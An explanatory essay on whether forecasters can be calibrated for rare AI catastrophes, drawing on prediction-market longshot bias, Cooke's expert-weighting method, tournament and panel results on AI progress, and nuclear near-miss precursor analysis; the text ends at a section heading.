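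Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, concede that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could judge tail risks (rare and extreme events). They expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, though they say nobody knows how quickly. They were answering Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" because it tried to judge extreme risks with short tournaments. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the programme never had that aim, and that governments can't prepare for every conceivable disaster, so anyone who chooses which ones to fund preparations for is already making rough probability judgments. That is a good reason to try to improve such judgments, but it isn't evidence that superforecasters make them well.

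Metaculus, a public forecasting website, summarizes its record as an average Brier score. For questions resolved by mid-March 2023, the community forecast scored 0.126 averaged over each question's lifetime and 0.092 at resolution. Because these are Brier scores, neither figure tests any particular low probability.

### Betting markets

Prediction markets provide forecasts at lower probabilities. A contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 5 cents can be read as a 5% forecast. Gamblers have long paid too much for outsiders and too little for likely winners, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overestimated low chances of winning.

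Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found the bias in data from 2021 to April 2025 on Kalshi, a licensed American prediction market. Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. Fees explain little of this, since the fee on a 5-cent contract was about a third of a cent and only one side of each trade paid it. Before fees, a 60% loss on 5-cent contracts would mean that they paid out 2% of the time. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found a related habit of betting too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no".

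The Kalshi study has 106,209 prices between 1 and 10 cents, but its full set of prices comes from only 12,403 events. Bürgi and colleagues recorded the same contract on up to eleven days, and those prices share one outcome. Contracts on the same event are also related, because if one actress wins an Oscar, her rivals lose. Each "yes" at 5 cents also has a matching "no" at 95 cents, and counting both would double the apparent sample without adding information. The researchers therefore used only the "yes" side in their statistical tests and allowed for correlation within events. The bias remained in every year, though it was weaker in 2025. Kalshi's lowest price was 1 cent, so the study has no data on probabilities below 1%.

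Polymarket, a larger prediction market, provides far more data but a less certain answer. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades, including 100.7 million purchases below 10 cents whose outcome was known. Polymarket groups related markets under a parent event, such as the 2024 presidential election, which had a separate market for each candidate. The result for longshots depends on what one averages over.

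| How the purchases below 10 cents are averaged | Return | 95% interval | Payout rate minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each market counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
| Each parent event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

Longshots did worse in parent events with many markets, which dominate the first row, and in the events that attracted the most money, which dominate the second.

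The second row shows roughly how much information correlated outcomes contain. Its contracts cost about 1.2 cents on average, and just under 1% of them paid out. The margin of error on that payout rate is about ±0.32 percentage points, which is what roughly 3,500 independent bets of equal size would give. The hundred million purchases were no more informative than that because so many of them shared an outcome and a few events accounted for so much of the money.

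In the first row, buyers lost money even though the average payout rate was slightly above the average price. This can happen because a return measures the error in proportion to the price. Suppose contracts at 1 cent pay out 0.5% of the time and contracts at 9 cents pay out 10.5% of the time. The payout rate exceeds the price by an average of half a percentage point, but buyers lose half their money on the 1-cent contracts and gain only a sixth on the 9-cent ones. For catastrophes, the proportional error is the one that matters, and an average in percentage points can hide it. The study also puts all prices below 1 cent in a single group, so it does not assess forecasts of 0.5% and 0.01% separately.

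A price also reflects more than belief. Some people may buy longshots because they enjoy the chance of a large win, and traders discount a payout they expect only in several months. The bias also varies across subjects. In Polymarket's weather markets, longshots lost 25% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted each market equally and gained 25% when they pooled the purchases.

A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Expectation Formation in an Evolving Game of Uncertainty* (Foster, Frijters and colleagues, 2018), people bet on a car in a computerized race. Before the start and at three pit stops, they said how many times in 1,000 their car would win from that position. The researchers then simulated the rest of the race many times to find the actual probability. Players overstated low chances and understated high ones, and practice over six races helped only a little.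 Rerunning the race on a computer supplies as many outcomes as needed, but this method can't be used to check forecasts about the next thirty years because those years can't be rerun.

Market prices and laboratory players thus tended to overstate small chances, while Tetlock's experts and the overconfident tournament forecasters understated them. The choice of questions may explain part of this difference. Whatever the reason, we can't apply a correction from one of these settings to a forecast about AI, because we wouldn't know whether to raise or lower the forecast.

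### Sentinel's small probabilities

Sentinel, a team that watches for early signs of global catastrophes, regularly publishes the kind of forecast needed for a better record. In October 2026, after reports that a technician at a Siberian laboratory had died of plague, its forecasters put a 0.7% chance (range 0.1% to 2%) on more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months. Alexander (2026), in *Top Forecasters On The Plague*, compared this with forecasts of 1% and 0.2% from two AI forecasters, and took the agreement as a strong sign that the incident was no direct cause for concern.

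He may well be right, but the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be, because all three forecasters relied on much the same public reports. We also won't be able to tell from the outcome which of them was best calibrated. A year without an outbreak would favour 0.2% over 1% by odds of only 1.008 to 1.

Alexander calls Sentinel's track record excellent but gives no figures for its small probabilities. The *Sentinel funding memo* (2024) cites Samotsvety, a forecasting team founded by Sentinel's cofounder Nuño Sempere, which won the CSET-Foretell competition with a relative Brier score "around twice as good" as the next team's. This is evidence of general skill, but a team could achieve it with poor forecasts near 1%. A list of all Sentinel's forecasts below 2%, with their outcomes, would be more relevant, though even among 300 independent events correctly forecast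 at 0.7%, only about two would be expected to happen.

Samotsvety's forecasts of larger disasters are harder to test. In *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, seven of its members estimated the chances of various catastrophes killing more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. This gives seven opinions about each of a few events, most of which will probably never happen. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that most of the tournament's existential-risk forecasts for 2030 were very low and have yet to resolve.

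### From the group to the individual

A group's pooled forecasts can be calibrated even when no member's are. Suppose that the events one forecaster calls 1% likely happen 0.2% of the time, and the events another calls 1% likely happen 1.8% of the time. If each makes 1,000 such forecasts, about 2 of the first forecaster's events will happen and about 18 of the second's. The pooled rate is then about 20 in 2,000, or 1%, which matches the forecasts even though the first forecaster overestimates the probabilities and the second underestimates them.

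The Good Judgment Project's data contain a milder version of this. Among people who had an hour's training and worked in teams, average confidence exceeded average accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation between individuals was 7.3 points. In the other groups it was between 9.4 and 12.5. Some of this spread was luck, because the average forecaster answered 65 questions, and chance alone would move a hit rate measured on that many independent questions by about six points.

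Statisticians separate luck from real differences with partial pooling, also called a hierarchical model. It treats each person's true rate as one draw from a distribution that describes the whole group, and it moves each person's record toward the group's average, by a larger amount if the record is short. In a simple version, someone who has seen y events in n forecasts gets the estimate

(y + kμ) / (n + k)

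where μ is the group's average rate and k is the number of forecasts that the group's average is worth. The more alike people are, the larger k is.

Suppose a group's 1% forecasts came true 2% of the time, and k is 200. A member who saw no events in 50 forecasts has a raw rate of 0% and an estimate of 1.6%. Another who saw two events in 50 has a raw rate of 4% and an estimate of 2.4%. Their estimates are close because their records are only weak evidence of a difference, and the two may well be equally good. A third member who saw 40 events in 1,000 forecasts also has a raw rate of 4%, but the estimate is 3.7% because it is based on 20 times as many forecasts.

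The model assumes that, before seeing the records, we have no reason to expect one member to differ from another in a particular direction. This is plausible for volunteers in the same tournament, but much less so for an AI safety researcher added to a group of generalists, since people choose that job partly because of what they believe about the risk. The model would pull its estimate for the researcher toward a group average that may not apply to her. Putting AI researchers in a separate group would solve this, but that group would then need its own record. Also, if everyone answers the same 50 questions, one surprising event raises all their rates together, and a simple model will wrongly attribute the increase to a habit of the group.

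Partial pooling estimates how good each forecaster is, while averaging combines their forecasts. Averaging can produce a poorly calibrated forecast even when each forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance, and two forecasters each learn a different, independent fact that cuts the odds tenfold. Each correctly says 0.1%. Someone who knew both facts would say 0.01%, so the average of the two forecasts is ten times too high.

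Mellers and colleagues describe the Good Judgment Project's remedy, which was to average the forecasts on an odds scale and then raise the result to a power estimated from past questions. A power above 1 pushes the forecast toward 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, as if the group knew more than its average member. A method that included this step beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%.

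The remedy is risky for rare events. A power of 1.5 would change a forecast of 40% to 35%, but it would change 1% to 0.1%, and the LEAP experts' 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 to less than 0.02%. Ordinary tournament questions can show whether the first change is an improvement, but they provide almost no evidence about the other two. The adjustment can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. If the two forecasters had each learned an independent fact that multiplied the odds of the disaster by ten, each would say about 9%, and someone who knew both facts would say 50%. A power above 1 would move the group's forecast from 9% toward zero.

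### What a pool can test about AI

A pool of varied 1% questions can show that someone is careless with small probabilities. If the events she calls 1% likely happen 10% of the time, 300 independent questions will produce about 30 events where she expected three, and luck could not explain that. This would be useful to know before relying on her 1% for AI. But lower probabilities require more questions. To expect three events, a tester needs 30 questions at 10%, 300 at 1%, and 1,000 at the LEAP experts' 0.3%. Pooling therefore takes far fewer questions to check people who think an AI catastrophe fairly likely than to check people who think it very unlikely.

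A forecaster can pass a pooled calibration test without knowing anything about AI. She might give 1% to a plague outbreak, a coup and an AI catastrophe because all three sound alarming and most alarming things don't happen. If the pool consists mainly of outbreaks and coups, and about 1% of them occur, she will appear well calibrated whether the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.01% or 20%.

Asking only about AI would make the test more relevant but yield fewer outcomes. If 15 of the 300 questions concern AI, and 1% is the right probability for each, there is only about a one-in-seven chance that any of the 15 events will happen. Their outcomes would probably also share causes, since a single unexpectedly capable model could make several of the events happen within months. If one such event raised the chance of each of the others from 1% to about 21% (a correlation of 0.2), the 15 questions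 would be worth about four independent ones, and 300 AI questions would be worth only about five.

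## Does a good record on questions that resolve carry over to catastrophes?

Rare AI events happen too seldom to test anyone on, but many ordinary questions about AI, engineering and politics have resolved or soon will. A tester can score people on those questions and then trust the best scorers more when they judge a catastrophe. This approach depends on transfer, the degree to which calibration measured on test questions holds for judgments about the catastrophe. Engineers have used it since the late 1980s, and forecasting researchers are now trying it on questions about AI.

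### Seed questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, the classical model. Each expert answers two sets of questions. The first set covers the quantities that the client wants to know and nobody can yet measure. The second consists of seed questions from the expert's own field, whose answers the tester knows or will soon know. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, in which analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

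An expert usually states three numbers for each question. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. These quantiles create four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is calibrated, the true values of many seed questions should fall into the four intervals in roughly those proportions. The analyst measures the mismatch between the observed shares s and the expected shares p with

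I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

which is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through luck. To find it, the analyst multiplies I by twice the number of seed questions and looks up the result in a standard table, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the name "statistical accuracy", because engineers tend to think that calibrating an expert means adjusting her answers.

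An expert could get a good calibration score with uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. The analyst takes a background range of width W that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, with a margin of 10%. If an expert's four intervals have probabilities pᵢ and widths wᵢ, the information score for that question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢW / wᵢ). On a background range from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

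An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores if her calibration score is above a threshold, and zero if it is below. The analyst normally chooses the threshold that gives the combined forecast the best score. The following example uses an invented panel and ten seed questions.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
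|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 75% |
| Vague | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 25% |
| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

The overconfident expert sounds the most knowledgeable because her ranges are the narrowest, but they contained only four of the ten true values when they should have contained nine.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

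Real experts often resemble the third row. Cooke and his coauthors reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts, and about three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 5%. To test whether the differences between experts were due to luck, they shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, a thousand times per panel. If they were, the real panel's average calibration score would beat 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. So some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least within one field and one sitting.

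Showing that the weights improve answers to the client's own questions is harder, because the true answers rarely become known. Researchers therefore use some of the seed questions to set the weights and score the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, and the weighted forecast beat a plain average of the experts in 26 of 33 studies. In the larger set, Cooke and colleagues found the same result in 42 of 49 studies.

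"Beat" here means scoring higher on the product of calibration and information, and the gain came from information. On the held-out questions, the weighted forecasts had an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for the plain average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The weights therefore produced narrower ranges with slightly worse calibration, which is a worthwhile exchange for someone designing a dam. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether events an expert gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time.

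Critics have also questioned the size of the advantage. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and predicted it using weights based on the others. These weights did better than equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same technique in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009). Colson and Cooke report that they found no significant difference from equal weights across 40 studies.

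Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question biases the test against the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%. Leaving out any result shifts weight toward the expert who thought that result less likely.

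They are right about the bias, but the example also shows how much the weights can depend on a single question. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, Cooke and his coauthors left out three questions at a time. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one trial, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that this kind of check supports the method but not any particular set of weights. They also concede that the results might not extend to the client's questions if the differences among experts came from something peculiar to the seed questions.

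### Seed questions for yes-or-no events

An AI catastrophe either happens or does not, so experts can't use quantiles to forecast it. For such events, Cooke's method sorts an expert's forecasts into bins by stated probability and compares each bin's probability with how often the events in it happened. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) cites a rule of thumb that every bin should have at least four expected events and four expected non-events. A bin for 1% forecasts therefore needs at least 400 seed questions, but experts will typically answer a few dozen at most.

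Hanea and Nane use ten bins, each ten percentage points wide, so a forecast of 0.3% counts the same as one of 9%. They propose a new score that needs fewer questions, but it compares only the total number of events with the total the expert expected. The forecaster from the invented record in the first section would pass, because her total was nearly right even though her 1% forecasts were three times too low. Hanea and Nane know of only a couple of real applications of Cooke's score to events of this kind.

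None of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke list concerns AI. Their subjects include ice sheets, tobacco, obesity and the carp of Lake Erie, and the applications that Cooke and his coauthors highlight range from nuclear safety to volcanoes. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *Scalable Delphi* experiment with hidden benchmark results, which tested language models instead of human experts. It would be easy to run a similar test on human experts by asking them for quantiles for the next model's score on a benchmark, or for the number of AI incidents that newspapers will report next quarter. The test would identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, but an expert who gives well-calibrated ranges for next quarter's incidents could still have no idea whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

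### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to link short-run accuracy with views on catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Some questions would resolve within three years, and others were about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

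Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat either of two very simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

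The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was significant, so accuracy was almost no help in predicting who would give a high or low estimate of the risk from AI.

One explanation is that skill at short-run questions has nothing to do with beliefs about the long run. But the tournament could have missed a real relationship, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose better forecasters give lower estimates of long-run risk, with a correlation of −0.3 between lasting skill and the estimate, and lasting skill explains a fifth of the variation in scores while luck explains the rest. The expected correlation between scores and estimates is then −0.3 × √0.2 ≈ −0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.15 in either direction to be significant,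 so a tournament of this size would miss the relationship more often than not. The one-fifth is a guess, but a low figure is plausible. The organisers recruited people who were already good forecasters, which leaves little difference in skill to measure, and a score that combines questions about hydrogen prices and AI benchmarks may hide someone's skill at either.

A significant correlation would not have settled much either, because some people habitually expect little to change. Over three quiet years, this habit improves their scores and also lowers their estimates of catastrophe, so accuracy and low estimates would be correlated even if the low estimates were wrong.

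Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants in the same tournament who were most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed either side's views. Karger and his coauthors suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views once any embarrassing result is far enough away. This may be true, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is much more capable than today's would also make ordinary forecasts for the next three years. Under either explanation, the short-run questions barely test the disagreement, because the two sides answered them similarly.

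### The record on AI progress

The tournament's forecasters clearly underestimated progress in AI. They gave low probabilities to the results that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, and to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
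| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the columns. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If together they count as one independent question, they favour the specialists by only about 2.8 to 1. Both groups clearly underestimated the speed of progress, but it is less clear how much better the specialists were.

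Later forecasts contain the same error. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts for the previous 18 months, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

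The most striking miss was on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people took part and the question required publication in a journal. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median probability was 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, even though a solution found with AI's help would have counted. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters still gave a 5% chance of a solution that year. That September, AI solved one of the problems by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", as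 Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported.

Some LEAP panellists gave low probabilities for good reasons that had little to do with AI. The prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and several panellists thought this made the early dates nearly impossible. Others wrongly argued that AI of the current kind could not produce the deep new ideas that the problems require.

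A 5% forecast that comes true is weak evidence of miscalibration, since one in twenty such forecasts should come true. Picking it out because it came true is another instance of the forecaster's dilemma, which is one reason to prefer records where somebody fixed the list of questions in advance.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 had such a list, and its results are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of them fairly junior and worried about AI. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

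| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (use of a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

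These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. So people who feared AI were able to forecast AI benchmark results a year ahead without a large bias. This is only weak evidence that their fears are justified, because those who expected AI to match humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

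Forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate the risk of catastrophe. That risk depends on both the probability that AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe by some date and the probability that it then causes one.

A superforecaster might estimate a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by multiplying a 10% chance that AI becomes capable enough by a 3% chance that catastrophe follows. If she raises the 10% to 50% because of her record on AI progress, her estimate becomes 1.5%, a fivefold increase that a government might well care about. But even if she became certain that AI would be capable enough, her estimate could not exceed 3% unless she also changed the second number, which benchmark results have not tested.

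Real disagreements can be much wider than this. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants put it at 20%, and the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Even if the sceptics had given sufficiently capable AI only a one-in-ten chance of arriving this century, becoming certain that it would arrive would raise their forecast only to 1.2%. Most of the gap must therefore come from different views of what capable AI would do.

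There are two reasons to think the second number should rise as well. First, if AI improves faster than people expect, they have less time to prepare for each new capability, which makes it more dangerous. Second, the errors about AI may come from a general reluctance to believe in dramatic change, which would distort forecasts of harm too.

The tournament gives some evidence against a general reluctance, because the same superforecasters expected too much change in climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in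 both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better record on AI could reflect insight, or specialists' usual optimism about a field that happened to advance quickly.

Sceptics reply that capability and harm are different questions, and the record partly supports them. Todd points out that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI has passed several milestones much earlier than expected, while the economy has carried on roughly as before. Anyone who thought that solving a Millennium Problem would bring mass unemployment within weeks should now expect such a capability to have smaller effects. But this is weak evidence about catastrophe if the danger begins only at a level of capability that AI has not yet reached.

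Some questions fall between capability and harm. In the 2025 survey, forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and it did. They gave 60% and 65% to smaller increases for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own, and both happened. But these ratings describe what a model could do, and three from the same company in the same year count as little more than one outcome. The forecasts about a virology test and a wet-lab trial, which belong with conditional trees, bear more directly on harm.

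Sceptics who relied on slow AI progress should therefore raise their estimates roughly in proportion to how wrong they were about its speed. But the record is no reason for them to adopt someone else's 10% or 20% when most of that figure depends on a view of what AI will do once it is capable.

### How accuracy falls with time

Even a perfect record over three years would cover only a small part of the time to 2050 or 2100. Over longer periods, a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the level. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annual revenue of $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many of the survey's forecasters seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year. A year later the total, now including xAI, was $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times as much. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple was too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year,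 and would be too low by a factor of about ten if both growth rates continued for five years.

Tetlock and colleagues' study of national borders and nuclear weapons, mentioned above, is one of the few with long-range forecasts that have resolved. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters made predictions for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but had no advantage in predicting border changes, even at shorter range. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders. If AI follows the same pattern, it matters a great deal whether the specialists' better results on the four AI outcomes reflect real expertise.

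A forecaster who is less accurate about 2050 than about next year can still be well calibrated if she moves her forecasts toward the base rate by the right amount, although her discrimination will decline. This is feasible for questions about borders and nuclear weapons, where there is a historical rate of change to use. There is no comparable rate for an AI catastrophe, which is why Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

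Long-range forecasts about AI have also been unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys a year apart, the median date at which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Nobody can calculate a calibration score from these shifts, but a forecast that moves 48 years in a single year cannot have been based on much evidence.

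Longer records are slowly becoming available. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) was able to score 69 of the 111 AI questions that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned in 2019. Their horizons ran from six months to more than six years.

### When transfer is plausible

A good record is most likely to carry over to catastrophes if the test questions require the same skill as judging catastrophes, depend on the same causes, involve probabilities in the same range and have a similar time horizon. Each existing record meets some of these conditions.

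| Record | Skill | Causes | Probabilities | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed questions in Cooke's model | Stating honest ranges for quantities | Those of the expert's own field | Usually 5% to 95% | Answer known now or soon |
| Tournament questions resolved by 2025 | Forecasting events and trends | Mostly unrelated to AI | Often low | Up to three years |
| Forecasts of AI benchmarks | Projecting technical progress | Partly shared, since they depend on AI's speed | Mostly above 2% | One to three years |
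| Borders and nuclear weapons | Judging rare political change | Unrelated to AI | Low | 5 to 25 years |
| **AI catastrophe** | Judging what very capable AI would do | | 0.3% to above 10% | 2030 to 2100 |

The questions about benchmarks most resemble catastrophe questions in their causes, and the questions about borders most resemble them in their time horizon. A forecaster who did well on both would deserve more trust than one who did well on neither, but she would still not have shown that she can judge what very capable AI would do.

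There is better evidence that the skill itself lasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that superforecasters kept their lead across several years of geopolitical questions. But they still made the largest errors about AI. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because methods that work in every other field seem to fail there, though he adds that some experts see no problem. He also notes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still have to find out how this success declines on other kinds of questions. The superforecasters' errors about AI are a warning against relying on AI forecasters for questions about catastrophe just because they do well on ordinary ones.

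LEAP could provide better evidence, because the same people answer questions about AI progress and AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the organisers' plan to identify the panellists who were most accurate on AI progress and see what they believe about other topics. More questions from the 2022 tournament will also resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and specialists gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, and if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

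That question is still about capability. LEAP's question about a smaller AI harm comes closer to catastrophe, because it is about what AI will do to people, and the harm shares many causes with a larger disaster. Its weakness is that the experts gave the harm a 62% chance by 2050, and someone who is right about a 62% event may still be wrong by a factor of ten about a 2% one.

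## Can near misses and smaller accidents stand in for the catastrophe?

Smaller events can test forecasters, but engineers and statisticians also use them to estimate the probability of the catastrophe itself. They either judge how close each near miss came to disaster or use the sizes of past accidents to work out how often a huge one should occur. Near misses and small accidents are common enough to count, but it is hard to know how they relate to an event that hasn't happened.

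### Near misses at nuclear plants

Since 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed precursors, which are near misses or partial failures that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core. Power companies have to report certain failures, and in 2024 they filed 165 reports. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), reviewers set 141 of these aside and analysts examined the other 24. Nine were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth that nobody had reported.

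The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts rate an event. They take a computer model of the plant, mark the broken equipment as failed, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If an event disrupted the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the probability of core damage given that event. If a pump was broken for three months but never needed, the result is the added probability of core damage over those three months. An event generally counts as a precursor if its rating is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

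To estimate how often accidents should happen, the analyst adds up the ratings and divides by the years of operation. The reasoning is that if a near miss with a 10% chance of becoming an accident occurs once every 20 years, it should cause an accident about once every 200 years. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, write the expected number of accidents as

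E = Σ Pr(accident | precursor i) × Pr(precursor i)

and replace the sum over everything that could happen with a sum over the precursors that did happen.

Suppose an industry had four precursors in 20 years, and analysts gave them conditional probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.001. These add up to 0.121, or about 0.6% a year. The largest accounts for 83% of the total, so a percentage error in it changes the estimate far more than the same percentage error in any of the others.

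| Ratings | Estimated risk per year |
|---|---|
| As judged | 0.6% |
| The 0.1 should have been 0.3 | 1.6% |
| The 0.1 should have been 0.03 | 0.26% |
| Both 0.01s should have been 0.03 | 0.8% |
| The 0.001 should have been 0.01 | 0.65% |

The industry's accident record can't be used to correct the 0.1 rating, because even if all four ratings were right, there was an 88% chance of 20 years without an accident. The accident rate would still be uncertain if the 0.1 were exactly right. A near miss that serious occurred only once, which is consistent with a true rate of such near misses anywhere from one every four years to one every 800.

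Real totals depend just as heavily on a few events. The NRC found 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk.

### Were the ratings any good?

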